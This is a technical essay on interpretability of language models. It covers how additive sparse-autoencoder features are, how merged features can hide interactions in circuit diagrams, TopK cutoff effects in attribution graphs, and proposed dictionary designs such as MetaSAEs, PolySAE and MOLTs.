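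An additive prediction of y(S) is a constant plus one number for each feature in S. If every feature has a 50% chance of being in S, the residual is

SAR = (variance of y that the best additive prediction misses) / (total variance of y)

A value of 0.05 means separate effects explain 95% of the variance. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sample 384 per prompt. They fit the prediction on 256 of them and estimate the residual on the other 128. When they drew new subsets for the same prompts, the estimate typically varied by about 14%.

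### Residuals in three models

The main experiments cover six behaviours in three models. The table gives the median residual over 1,000 prompts:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
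| Naming the recipient of an action | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

The features' separate effects explain more than 90% of the variance in every case, and agreement is more additive than factual recall in all three models. Interactions between pairs of features explain most of the remaining variance. In Mistral, for example, they explain about 83% of it for factual recall.

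Ma and colleagues also tested how well the predictions rank subsets not used for fitting. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs raised the average rank correlation from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Adding 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms instead gave worse rankings in all 18 settings, so the gain isn't due only to the extra parameters.

The low residuals could come from the models rather than from the SAE features. To check this, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space and add up to the same total, so only the division into parts changes. The learned features had a lower residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the gap was large for agreement (0.0218 against 0.1196) but almost zero for comparing numbers (0.0646 against 0.0656).

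The residual also depends on the layer. For factual recall in Mistral, it fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.055 at layer 24. The random mixtures showed the same trend in most comparisons, so part of the fall is probably because features have fewer remaining layers in which to interact. All the values in the table come from fairly late layers, so they provide little evidence about how earlier layers combine concepts.

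Features that researchers add to a model can interact much more strongly than those already active on a prompt. When Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on an exam benchmark, the residual was 0.64. Including pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78, which still leaves a lot unexplained.

### An interaction inside one feature

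The residual measures interactions between features, so it can't detect an interaction inside one. This is an inference from the definition, and the experiments didn't test it. Take a model whose output is y = ab, where a and b are 1 or 0, and suppose each concept has its own feature. The best additive prediction is a/2 + b/2 − ¼:

| Features kept | y | Additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
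| neither | 0 | −¼ | ¼ |
| a | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| b | 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| a and b | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |

The average squared error is 1/16. The variance of y is 3/16, because y is 1 a quarter of the time. The residual is therefore (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3.

If the dictionary has one merged feature c for both concepts, there are only two subsets, one with c, where y is 1, and one without it, where y is 0. An additive prediction that starts at 0 and adds 1 when c is present matches both subsets exactly, so the residual is 0.

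The AND gate from the opening example outputs 2ab, and doubling the output doesn't affect the residual. With the adding model included, the results are:

| | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1/3 | 0 |
| Adding model | 0 | 0 |

A residual of 0 can therefore mean either that the model adds the concepts or that the dictionary has merged them. Researchers who chose between dictionaries by this measure would prefer the merged one for the AND gate. Comparing with random mixtures doesn't distinguish these cases, because each mixture spreads concepts over many parts, while a merged feature puts two concepts into one part.

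This makes the low residuals for agreement harder to interpret. Pythia's agreement circuit has a node labelled "End of plural NPs, promotes plural verbs". If the SAEs in these larger models have similar features, number and position combine inside a node, where the residual can't measure their interaction.

Even when the concepts do have separate features, a small residual is also weak evidence that they act independently. Suppose the output is ab plus ½ for each of 14 other features that is active. Each of the 14 adds 1/16 to the variance, so the total is 3/16 + 14/16 = 17/16, and the residual is 1/17 ≈ 0.06. This is about the size of the values measured for factual recall, even though the output in this example includes a complete AND gate.

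The merged dictionary doesn't provide the directions of a and b. A researcher who knew them from another source could subtract each one separately instead of removing c as a whole, and the residual for the AND gate would then be 1/3 again.

Tests that sort connections into logic gates have the same limitation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use two kinds of experiment on circuits whose nodes are parts of the model, such as attention heads. One removes an input from a normal run, and the other restores an input to a run in which the inputs carry the wrong information. For a gate with two inputs, the effects are:

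| Gate | Removing one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | output lost | no effect |
| OR | no effect | output restored |
| ADDER | part of output lost | part of output restored |

Experiments that remove inputs and experiments that restore them can together distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates, while the usual practice of only removing inputs misses parts of OR gates. But if a feature that merges two concepts is the only input, removing it eliminates the whole output and restoring it brings the whole output back, whatever the model does with the two concepts. Chen and colleagues allow an ADDER to have a single input, so their method would classify the feature as an ADDER input, even in a diagram of the AND gate.

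### Features just below the cutoff

Ma and colleagues measure the model's output after each removal, so they don't need to know how later features respond, but a circuit diagram has to predict that response. Li (2026) shows in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that the usual prediction is often wrong for TopK SAEs.

In a TopK SAE, the cutoff is the smallest pre-activation among the K features it keeps. Suppose K is 2 and three features have pre-activations of 1.00, 0.60 and 0.58, so the SAE keeps the first two. If an ablation in the previous layer lowers the second pre-activation by only 0.05, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 0.60 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 0.58.

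The usual graph misses this swap because its nodes are the features that were active before the ablation. It predicts that the middle feature will fall to 0.55 and the third will stay at 0. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its pre-activation has to move before the feature enters or leaves the selection.

Li measured how often such swaps happen in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

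The proposed remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to each feature's pre-activation, including features that TopK had not selected, and then applies the TopK rule again. Li divides the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the median score fell from 0.739 with the usual graph to 0.121 with the margin graph.

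The problem is much smaller for ReLU SAEs, whose activations shrink gradually to zero. The usual graph's error for them was only 0.075. Li didn't test JumpReLU dictionaries, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs. JumpReLU activations also jump, but each feature has its own threshold, so one feature turning off doesn't let another take its place.

The margin graph loses its advantage when researchers ablate many features together, as they often do with supernodes. On the same Pythia-70M pair, ablating all 16 selected features gave an error of 0.670 for the margin graph and 0.631 for the usual one. Rerunning the model gives exact results, and on a data-centre GPU it took about 3 milliseconds for 48 ablations, compared with 10 milliseconds for the margin graph. A researcher who only wants to know which features change is better off rerunning the model.

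### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li also tested whether the margin graph predicts the model's behaviour better, and found the opposite. On subject-verb agreement, Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the verb logits with the real effect of the intervention. The table gives the average error over 4,893 interventions:

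| Activations written back | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Usual graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even predictions from the exact activations did worse than assuming no change, so the margin graph's remaining errors can't be the main reason for the failure. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes abruptly. In the real model, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct changes at the same time and cancels much of the jump. Li's test kept that part at its old value. In the five public pairs, the entering and leaving features typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own vector.

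In many of these swaps, therefore, the SAE's description of a vector seems to change more than the vector itself. The evidence about the output comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, so it doesn't show that the usual graph is generally the better guide to behaviour.

### When the parts of a merged feature appear

These swaps could make ablating a merged feature misleading. Suppose an SAE for one layer has a "blue square" feature, and the SAE for the next layer has features for both "blue square" and "blue". The input contains blue with strength 1 and square with strength 0.5, and the model passes both on unchanged. The next SAE keeps only its strongest feature.

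The merged feature in the first layer has an activation of 1.06 and writes 0.75 of each concept, so it slightly understates blue and overstates square. Ablating it subtracts 0.75 from each, which leaves 0.25 of blue in the stream. Halving it leaves 0.625. The next layer's pre-activations are then:

| First layer's merged feature | "Blue square" | "Blue" | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.06 | 1.00 | "blue square" |
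| halved | 0.53 | 0.625 | "blue" |
| ablated | 0 | 0.25 | "blue" |

The "blue" feature starts just below the cutoff. When the researcher halves the merged feature, the activation of "blue" rises from 0 to 0.625, although the amount of blue in the stream falls from 1 to 0.625. A researcher who looked only at activations could wrongly conclude that "blue square" normally suppresses "blue", or that the model is making up for the loss. The usual graph would miss the newly active "blue" feature and predict an activation of 0.53 for "blue square" after the halving.

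No one seems to have tested how often this happens. Li counts the features that enter but doesn't check whether they stand for parts of a feature that left. Comparing the decoder columns of the entering and leaving features could test this. Listing the features just below the cutoff before any ablation would also be useful, since separate features for the two concepts may be among them.

Another of Li's results suggests such a list would be useful. Li trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts and tried to rebuild the graph of one pair from the features of another. All the features together recovered 85% of the graph's squared size, but the selected ones alone recovered only 47%. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. Much of what appears in one dictionary's diagram therefore falls just below the cutoff in another's.

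### Four prompts

A more direct check is to vary the concepts in the prompt. The researcher writes four prompts: one with both concepts, one with each alone, and one with neither. They then compare the model's output on each prompt with the circuit's prediction. This tests whether the circuit's account of the two concepts holds on other prompts, whereas perturbation tests like those of Ameisen and colleagues test whether a graph predicts the effects of interventions on its own prompt.

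To get the circuit's predictions in the opening example, the researcher reads the activation of the merged feature c on each prompt and multiplies it by 2, the weight of the arrow from c to the output. The table covers both rules for c, the strict ReLU(a + b − 1) and the looser ReLU((a + b)/2):

| Prompt contains | AND gate | Adding model | Circuit, strict rule | Circuit, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
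| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each circuit matches one model on all four prompts. For the other model, it is off by 1 on each single-concept prompt. The label "a and b" suggests the strict column, so the check can also reveal a misleading label on an accurate feature.

A test should compare all four outputs, not just the interaction. A model that computes 2a and ignores b gives 0, 2, 0 and 2. Its interaction is 0, like the looser circuit's, but that circuit is wrong about the effects of both concepts.

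The comparison should use logits, because effects that add in logits can look like an interaction in probabilities. Suppose the model chooses between two words, and each concept adds 2 to the difference between their logits, which starts at 0. The interaction in logits is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities of the word the concepts favor are about 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, so the interaction in probabilities is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28.

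The prompts should also differ as little as possible apart from the two concepts. If an unrelated change raises the output by 0.5 on only one of the four prompts, the measured interaction is wrong by 0.5. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured which SAE features changed consistently. In all 27 SAEs they tested, adding irrelevant context or wrapping the request in a new format changed features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. Replacing "blue" with "red" is therefore safer than deleting a phrase, and several sets of four prompts are better than one.

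The closest published method is probe prompting. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) check where the features from one attribution graph activate on four or five new prompts about related concepts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the new prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so they labelled it a feature that promotes "capital".

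In another test, suppressing the groups of features that this method produces for one US state and amplifying those for another changed the model's answer to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Random sets of features from the same layers did so in 0.7%. The method therefore finds features that affect the model's answers, but its new prompts don't systematically cover each of two concepts alone, both together, and neither. It also names a concept feature after the word on which it is most active, so a feature that needs two concepts to activate would get a label for only one.

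No one seems to have published the full four-prompt check for a merged feature in a language model's circuit. A circuit that passes may still show the interaction in the wrong layer. The lookup table for the double XOR model would pass because it gives the right output for every combination of inputs.

To find the layer, a researcher can apply the interaction formula to the residual stream vectors themselves. In a real model, the result would rarely be exactly zero, so the researcher would need to compare its size with the results for unrelated pairs of concepts. In the blue-square detector, where layer 1 stores colour and shape separately and layer 2 combines them, the calculation for layer 1 is

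(blue + square) − (blue + circle) − (red + square) + (red + circle) = 0

The layer-2 unit's output has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the concepts combine there. But the merged "blue square" feature in layer 1 is active only on the blue square, with an activation of √2, so its interaction is √2 − 0 − 0 + 0 ≈ 1.41. The vector that the feature describes has no interaction, so the SAE combined the concepts before the model did.

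## Dictionaries built to separate merged concepts

Finding a merged feature takes extra prompts and model runs, so several researchers have tried to train dictionaries that merge fewer concepts. Two proposals from 2026 change how an SAE learns or uses its features, and an older one replaces transcoder features with a different kind of unit. All three may give a better set of units, but a circuit diagram also has to show where the model combines them.

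### A penalty on features that are easy to rebuild

Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder columns, to take apart a finished dictionary. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two together. The second SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder columns, and the main SAE pays a penalty for every column that the second one rebuilds well:

penalty_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

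loss = SAE loss + λ × (average penalty over all features)

Here d_i is the decoder column of feature i and d̂_i is the second SAE's reconstruction of it. The parameter σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose σ² = 1 and each column has length 1. If the second SAE has directions for "blue" and "square", it reconstructs the "blue square" column exactly, and the penalty is exp(0) = 1. If a column is perpendicular to all of the second SAE's directions, the best reconstruction is zero, the squared error is 1, and the penalty is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

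The second SAE has to be small, or it could memorise the columns. Levinson gave it 1,800 features for a main SAE with 20,480, so it can only learn directions that many columns share. "Blue" is such a direction if the dictionary has features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. A merged feature whose parts appear nowhere else, like Olah's datapoint feature, would probably escape the penalty.

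Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the second. During the main SAE's steps, the second stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each of the main SAE's columns away from the second SAE's current reconstruction of it. The main SAE can lower the penalty by splitting "blue square" into two features, or by tilting the "blue square" column towards an unrelated direction. A tilt of 30° lowers the penalty from 1 to exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, but the feature then misses a quarter of the squared length of a blue square. This reconstruction error is the only part of the loss that favours splitting over tilting.

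### What the penalty changed in GPT-2 large

Levinson tried nine combinations of λ and σ² on layer 20 of GPT-2 large and selected λ = 0.3 and σ² = 1. The baseline is an SAE trained the same way without the penalty, and both have an L0 of 64.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average co-occurrence of features | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Interpretability score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
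| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Increase in the language model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The first row is a fall of 7.5%, and the third is a rise of 9.3%. The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a description of a feature, can tell real activating texts from altered ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score rose by 7.6%, but only 51.6% of the matched features improved.

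None of these numbers measures decomposability directly. The obvious test would be to train a fresh meta-SAE on each finished dictionary and compare how well it rebuilds the columns, as Leask and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small. Levinson uses co-occurrence as a substitute. For each pair of features, φ is the correlation between whether one is active at a token and whether the other is, and the table gives the mean absolute value of φ.

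Minimising this substitute can favour the wrong dictionary. In the dictionary with nine colour-shape combinations, any two features exclude each other, and φ is −1/8 for every pair. In the dictionary with three colours and three shapes, φ is −1/2 for the six pairs within a category and 0 for the nine pairs across categories. The average absolute value of φ is therefore lower for the merged dictionary (0.125) than for the separate one (0.2). Levinson acknowledges that splitting a feature could move co-occurrence in either direction, but expects the many small correlations in a large dictionary to dominate the average.

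The size of the effect is also uncertain. The reduction is only about 2% relative to four other ordinary SAEs, whose co-occurrence averaged about 0.00215. With λ = 1, co-occurrence rose by 2.6% to 3.8% and reconstruction error by 13% to 20%, so a stronger penalty doesn't always separate concepts better.

### Two meanings of "cookies"

Most of the examples of successful splits are words with several senses. In Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary SAE had one feature for both baked cookies and browser cookies. The SAE with the penalty had one feature for the food and two for browser cookies. In GPT-2 large, a feature for "too" split into one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too").

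These features respond to either of two meanings, like the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that responds to "red" or "transparent". A "blue square" feature responds only when both concepts are present, and it can hide an interaction between them. Splitting the "cookies" feature makes a label more accurate, but it doesn't show that the penalty would separate blue from square.

Even the "cookies" split seems incomplete. The old feature had a φ of 0.741 with the new food feature and 0.875 with one of the browser features. Given these values, the food and browser features must also correlate with each other, with a φ of at least 0.32, so they must be active together on many tokens. The browser feature's description also mentions weaker activity on food.

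The penalty might also damage conjunctions that the model really computes, because it depends only on what a feature writes, not on what activates it. If the model stores "blue square" along its own direction, the second SAE can't rebuild it from "blue" and "square", and the penalty stays low. The problem is more likely with features like the lookup-table features for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a transcoder has a feature for each of the ten pairs of last digits that give a 5, and all ten write "sum ends in 5", the second SAE can rebuild their decoder columns from a single direction. Each feature would then get a penalty near 1, even though each detects a different pair. This is a prediction about extending the method to transcoders, since Levinson trained only SAEs.

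### A decoder with products

An ordinary SAE can describe a combination that has its own direction only by giving it a feature. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder and let the decoder multiply activations together:

x̂ = b + A z + λ₂ B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

The term A z is the weighted sum of decoder columns. The list z ⊗ z contains every product of two activations, and B has a column for each. The last term does the same for products of three activations. If λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

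With 16,384 features, B would need about 268 million columns. Koromilas and colleagues avoid this by having all pairs share a few modes. Each mode is a weighted sum of the activations, which the decoder squares and multiplies by the mode's output direction. Squaring the sum produces products of pairs of activations, as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². For GPT-2 Small, 64 modes were enough, and they increased the SAE's size by about 3%.

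One of their examples is the word "Starbucks" in a text about beer brewed with espresso. Features for "star" and "coffee" are both active on it, and their product contributes something that neither contributes alone. Two modes with made-up weights show how this could work. The first computes (star + coffee)/√2 and the second computes (star − coffee)/√2. The decoder adds the square of the first along a "coffee brand" direction and subtracts the square of the second.

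| Active features | First mode squared | Second mode squared | Written along "coffee brand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| star | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| coffee | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| star and coffee | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, as in the AND gate from the opening example. "Star" and "coffee" keep their own columns, and a researcher can inspect their combination as a separate term.

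Koromilas and colleagues argue that a linear decoder can't distinguish "Starbucks" from a text where stars and coffee merely occur together. The new decoder can't either, unless the two cases differ in a third feature or in how strongly the shared features are active, because its output depends only on the activations.

### Results for PolySAE

Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE mainly on classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For each task, they picked the single feature that best separated the classes. Across four language models and three kinds of SAE, PolySAE raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, by about 8 points. Reconstruction error stayed about the same.

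They also report how much the scores improved with five features instead of one. Adding these gains gives the following averages over the three kinds of SAE:

| Model | Ordinary, 1 feature | PolySAE, 1 feature | Ordinary, 5 features | PolySAE, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
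| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With five features, the advantage remains in the two Pythia models but nearly disappears in Gemma, the largest model tested. The tests measure whether one feature tracks one broad label, so a dictionary could do well on them while still merging colour with shape.

The result most relevant to merging is that the strength of PolySAE's product terms is almost unrelated to how often features are active together. If the product terms only recorded frequent pairs, they would have the same fault as an ordinary dictionary. For each pair of features in GPT-2 Small, Koromilas and colleagues calculated the interaction strength, which is the length of what the decoder can write for that pair. Across a million web texts, this strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of the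 two activations had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, because covariance measures how activations vary together and so should track co-occurrence closely. Interaction strength comes from the trained weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, which share only 64 modes, so many rare pairs must get their strengths as a by-product of fitting other pairs. The 0.06 correlation shows that the product terms aren't just a list of common pairs, but not that they match combinations in the model.

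To see whether the terms made sense, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs. About 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their two features. That percentage is hard to judge without the rate for pairs that are active together but interact weakly.

The researchers also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. For example, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding the ordinary SAE's directions made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the two features' ordinary decoder columns and left out the product term, so the experiment suggests that PolySAE's individual features are better but doesn't test the interactions between them.

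### Where a product belongs in a circuit

The layer-1 vector in the blue-square detector is the sum of blue and square, so a product term adds nothing there. PolySAE makes separate features more useful when a combination has its own direction, but its encoder can still learn a single "blue square" feature, which remains the sparser description.

Suppose a PolySAE learns separate features for blue and square, and the layer-2 unit that combines colour and shape writes its output along a new direction. A PolySAE trained after layer 2 could describe the vector as blue, square and a product of the two, while one trained after layer 1 would have no such product. Comparing the two PolySAEs would show that the concepts combine in layer 2, which the merged diagram omits. Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs at only one layer of each model, so nobody seems to have tried this comparison.

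The product would still describe the vector and not the step that produced it. Let a layer-3 unit read only the new direction and output 1 on a blue square. By then the combination is in the residual stream, and subtracting blue doesn't remove it:

| Change after layer 2 | Model's output | Product term's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| subtract the blue direction | 1 | 0 |

The prediction is wrong because the PolySAE recomputes the combination from "blue" and "square" at every layer where it describes the combination. An ordinary ablation would hide this mistake. Setting the "blue" activation to zero also makes the product zero, so the researcher would subtract both "blue" and the new direction from the stream, and the output would fall to 0 as the diagram predicted. A separate "blue square" feature would be the better node here because the model has already computed the combination.

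Products also don't fit into attribution graphs, which sum the contributions of the edges into a feature. With a product term, the contribution of "star" depends on "coffee", so it has no fixed edge weight. One could draw the product as a node with two inputs, but this would require a rule for dividing credit between them. As Ma and colleagues point out, work of this kind describes representations and reconstruction, and doesn't test how features combine in the rest of the model.

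### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

The third proposal starts from the computation. Lindsey and colleagues introduced sparse mixtures of linear transforms, or MOLTs, in a July 2025 post of that name on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They were dissatisfied with lookup-table features such as "6 and 9", which they considered accurate in a sense but inefficient and blind to the structure behind the table. Like a transcoder, a MOLT learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input x:

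output = sum over transforms t of φ(e_t · x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

The first factor determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The matrix U_t V_t acts on the whole input, so the transform's output direction can change with x, while a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction.

If the model stores digits on a clock face with ten positions, ten transforms could replace a table of 100 features for adding them. For example, a transform that is active when the second number ends in 9 could rotate the first number's last digit by nine positions, taking 6 to 5 and 7 to 6. This illustrates what the architecture can express, but a trained MOLT might divide the computation differently.

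In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP's output better at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer model, MOLTs also matched the MLP's Jacobian more closely. This is stronger evidence about mechanism than low reconstruction error, which is weak evidence on its own. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small set of active neurons, followed by a trained linear map, preserved Gemma 3 4B's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output worse.

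A transform has no fixed output direction, so it can't be an ordinary node in an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues instead take nodes from SAEs before and after the layer and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. In the addition example, an edge from "6" to "sum ends in 5" could be labeled "second number ends in 9". The diagram would show both concepts and the layer where they interact, which neither SAE method does.

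The nodes are still SAE features, however, so a "blue square" feature would enter the transform already merged. The transforms can also hide a lot. Their matrices have ranks from 32 to 512, so each can handle that many independent directions at once, and one of the large transforms is active on Spanish text in general. Many edges in the early graphs go through transforms for words such as "is", and in one case a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which explains little. The mixture of decoders in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025), a related design, lets every transform have full rank by sharing parameters between them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their smaller matrices encourage narrower roles, but they haven't established this.

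### Tests with known circuits

No one seems to have published a circuit built with MetaSAEs or PolySAE. MOLTs have the preliminary attribution graphs, but no one has compared these with a circuit known in advance, which is the most important test here.

Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier attempt at better-organised dictionaries, show why such a test is worth running. They train nested parts of a dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves, so that specific features can't displace general ones. Shi and colleagues report that this cut a standard measure of such displacement from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma-2-2B. But on board-game models, where researchers know which properties the features should recover, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

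*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. In its first case study, a transcoder's output vectors were about 53% closer to the true ones than an SAE's, by cosine similarity. Running the same comparison on a transcoder trained with Levinson's penalty would show whether the penalty breaks up real units.

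Tests on the toy models would take even less compute. A PolySAE trained on each layer of the blue-square detector should have a product term after layer 2 and none before it. A MOLT trained on the absolute value model should have no path from input 2 to output 1, even when the data contain many copies of one point. The dictionaries should also be tested on a model with a genuine "6 and 9" unit, because a method that separates every pair of concepts would do well on the first two tests but fail this one.
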